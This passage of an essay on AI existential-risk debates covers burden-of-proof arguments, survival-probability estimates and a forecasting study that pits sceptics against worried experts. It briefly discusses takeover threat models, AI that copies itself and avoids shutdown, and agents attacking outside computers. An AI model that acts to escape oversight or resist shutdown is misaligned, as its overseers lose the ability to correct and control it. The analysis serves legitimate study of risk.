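- AI gets better and never worse.
- Intelligence always helps.
- Nobody knows how to align AI with human values.
- Resources are finite.
- Nobody can stop an AI that is more intelligent than people.

The post concludes that ruin is the ordinary claim and safety the extreme one.

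Most of these axioms are plausible in a weak form, but the argument needs them in a strong form. For example, AI has improved, but the argument requires it to keep improving until it far exceeds people. Resources are finite, but AI systems might not seek enough of them to cause a serious conflict. The last axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion. Even if each axiom independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

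One commenter replied that everyone thinks their own conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so if that made a claim ordinary, nobody would hold an extraordinary one. Another pointed out that a commercial AI system has to do roughly what its users want, so companies have to make some progress on alignment as they make AI more useful.

It is a more modest and ordinary claim that a much more capable agent whose goals conflict with yours can probably harm you. A beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to say which moves will do it. But the claim applies to AI systems only if they become such agents, which sceptics mostly doubt.

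The post also switches between claims, much as the sceptical argument does. It first defends the claim that AI could be harmful, which few people deny, but its conclusion is about ruin.

### Making sceptics explain how humanity survives

Cappelen and colleagues try to shift the burden of proof. Instead of only finding fault with stories of destruction, they say, sceptics should explain how humanity will survive. They consider the four ways described earlier (a technical barrier, a ban, harmless goals and reliable oversight) and find problems with each:

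- Companies are spending huge amounts of money and talent on overcoming technical barriers.
- A ban would require rivals to give up a race that each hopes to win.
- Companies will want AI workers that promote their own interests, often at the expense of other people's.
- Oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years while AI systems grew more powerful.

Their estimates of the probability of destruction range from 0.01% to about 81%, depending on the probability assigned to each way humanity could survive. They reject the lowest figure and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Suppose someone gives technical barriers and bans a combined 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that harmless goals or oversight would save humanity if barriers and bans failed.

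A sceptic could reasonably have that much confidence. Cappelen and colleagues also leave out survival for reasons nobody has thought of, though they mention that it could be added. If each of their four kinds of survival has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%. If there is also a 25% chance that something unforeseen saves humanity when those four fail, the risk falls to 4.7%. People in 1950 might have struggled to explain how humanity would avoid a nuclear war for the next 75 years, but that would have been only weak evidence that there would be one.

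The exercise shows that an estimate as low as 0.01% requires 90% confidence in each of the four, even after all the earlier ones have failed. But the estimates cover a few thousand years and include near-extinction and loss of autonomy, so they aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that sceptics tend to multiply the chances of things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people multiply the chances of things that must go right for it to survive. If there are four such events, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 6% chance of catastrophe and the other method gives 94%.

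The correct method depends on whether one safeguard is enough or all of them are necessary. Any one of Cappelen and colleagues' four safeguards would be enough, so multiplying their chances of failure is right. But oversight succeeds only if it works on every dangerous system. If there are 50 of them and oversight has an independent 99% chance of working on each, it has only about a 61% chance of working on all of them. A good estimate may therefore need to multiply chances of failure for some safeguards and chances of success for others.

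### Does a burden of proof add anything to a prior?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, discussed the burden of proof in his essay series *The Most Important Century*. Critics may say that anyone who expects AI to transform the world this century has a heavy burden, because there are so many centuries that living in the most important one would be a remarkable coincidence. Karnofsky replies that the present is already unusual. The world economy has recently grown far faster than it did for most of history, and this can't continue for long on a historical scale. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by about 10^86, which is far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy.

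This is a good answer to the point about coincidence, because it makes a period of great change less surprising. But it gives little reason to expect a catastrophe, since growth could end in a gentle slowdown.

In Bayes' theorem, a posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood ratio. If "the burden of proof is on you" means that the prior for your claim is low, it only restates the prior, and the speaker still has to explain why it is low. A sceptic's failure to describe how humanity will survive also does not imply any particular credence in catastrophe.

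The phrase can still be useful in deciding what to do. Courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, which isn't a claim about how many defendants are guilty. Similarly, if a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has a probability p, it is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the cost of a precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can therefore still want AI companies to show that their systems are safe, especially since the companies have most of the relevant information. It is also consistent to think catastrophe likely and oppose a precaution that wouldn't work.

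### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

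The participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online, and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for a million years.

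| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
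| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six worried participants lowered their forecasts of existential catastrophe and none raised them. Three of the six cited growing government and public attention to AI after GPT-4's release, rather than anything the sceptics had said. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

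Each group could list the other's main arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they changed their views so little. Both groups agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics thought that extinction required too many steps, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that people would probably solve the control problem. They also distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples. The worried group thought that aligning AI was difficult, that systems would seek power in pursuit of many different goals, and that competition would make companies careless.

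The sceptics relied on base rates less than their reputation suggests. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which is a judgement about past frequencies, and one mentioned the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. But three named the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the worried group, and none of their main arguments in the final survey was a base rate. The worried group also used a base rate, the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. One worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often such extinctions had happened.

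The groups also looked for questions whose answers would bring them closer together by 2030. The best question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, and a "no" would lower the median worried participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%. A typical pair of opponents could expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

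Sceptics with such low forecasts can't consistently expect to change their minds much. A person's credence today must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences they might have later. Someone whose credence is 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

If well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the worried group would become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts. Sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. By that standard, the agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 should have raised the sceptics' forecasts somewhat, though at the end of the year there was still no known case of an AI system copying itself and surviving for long without human help.

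Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who already disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. Their definition of existential catastrophe also excludes a permanent loss of human control in which most people survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction and thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. One worried participant lowered their forecast after deciding that an AI takeover was less likely to end in extinction or collapse.
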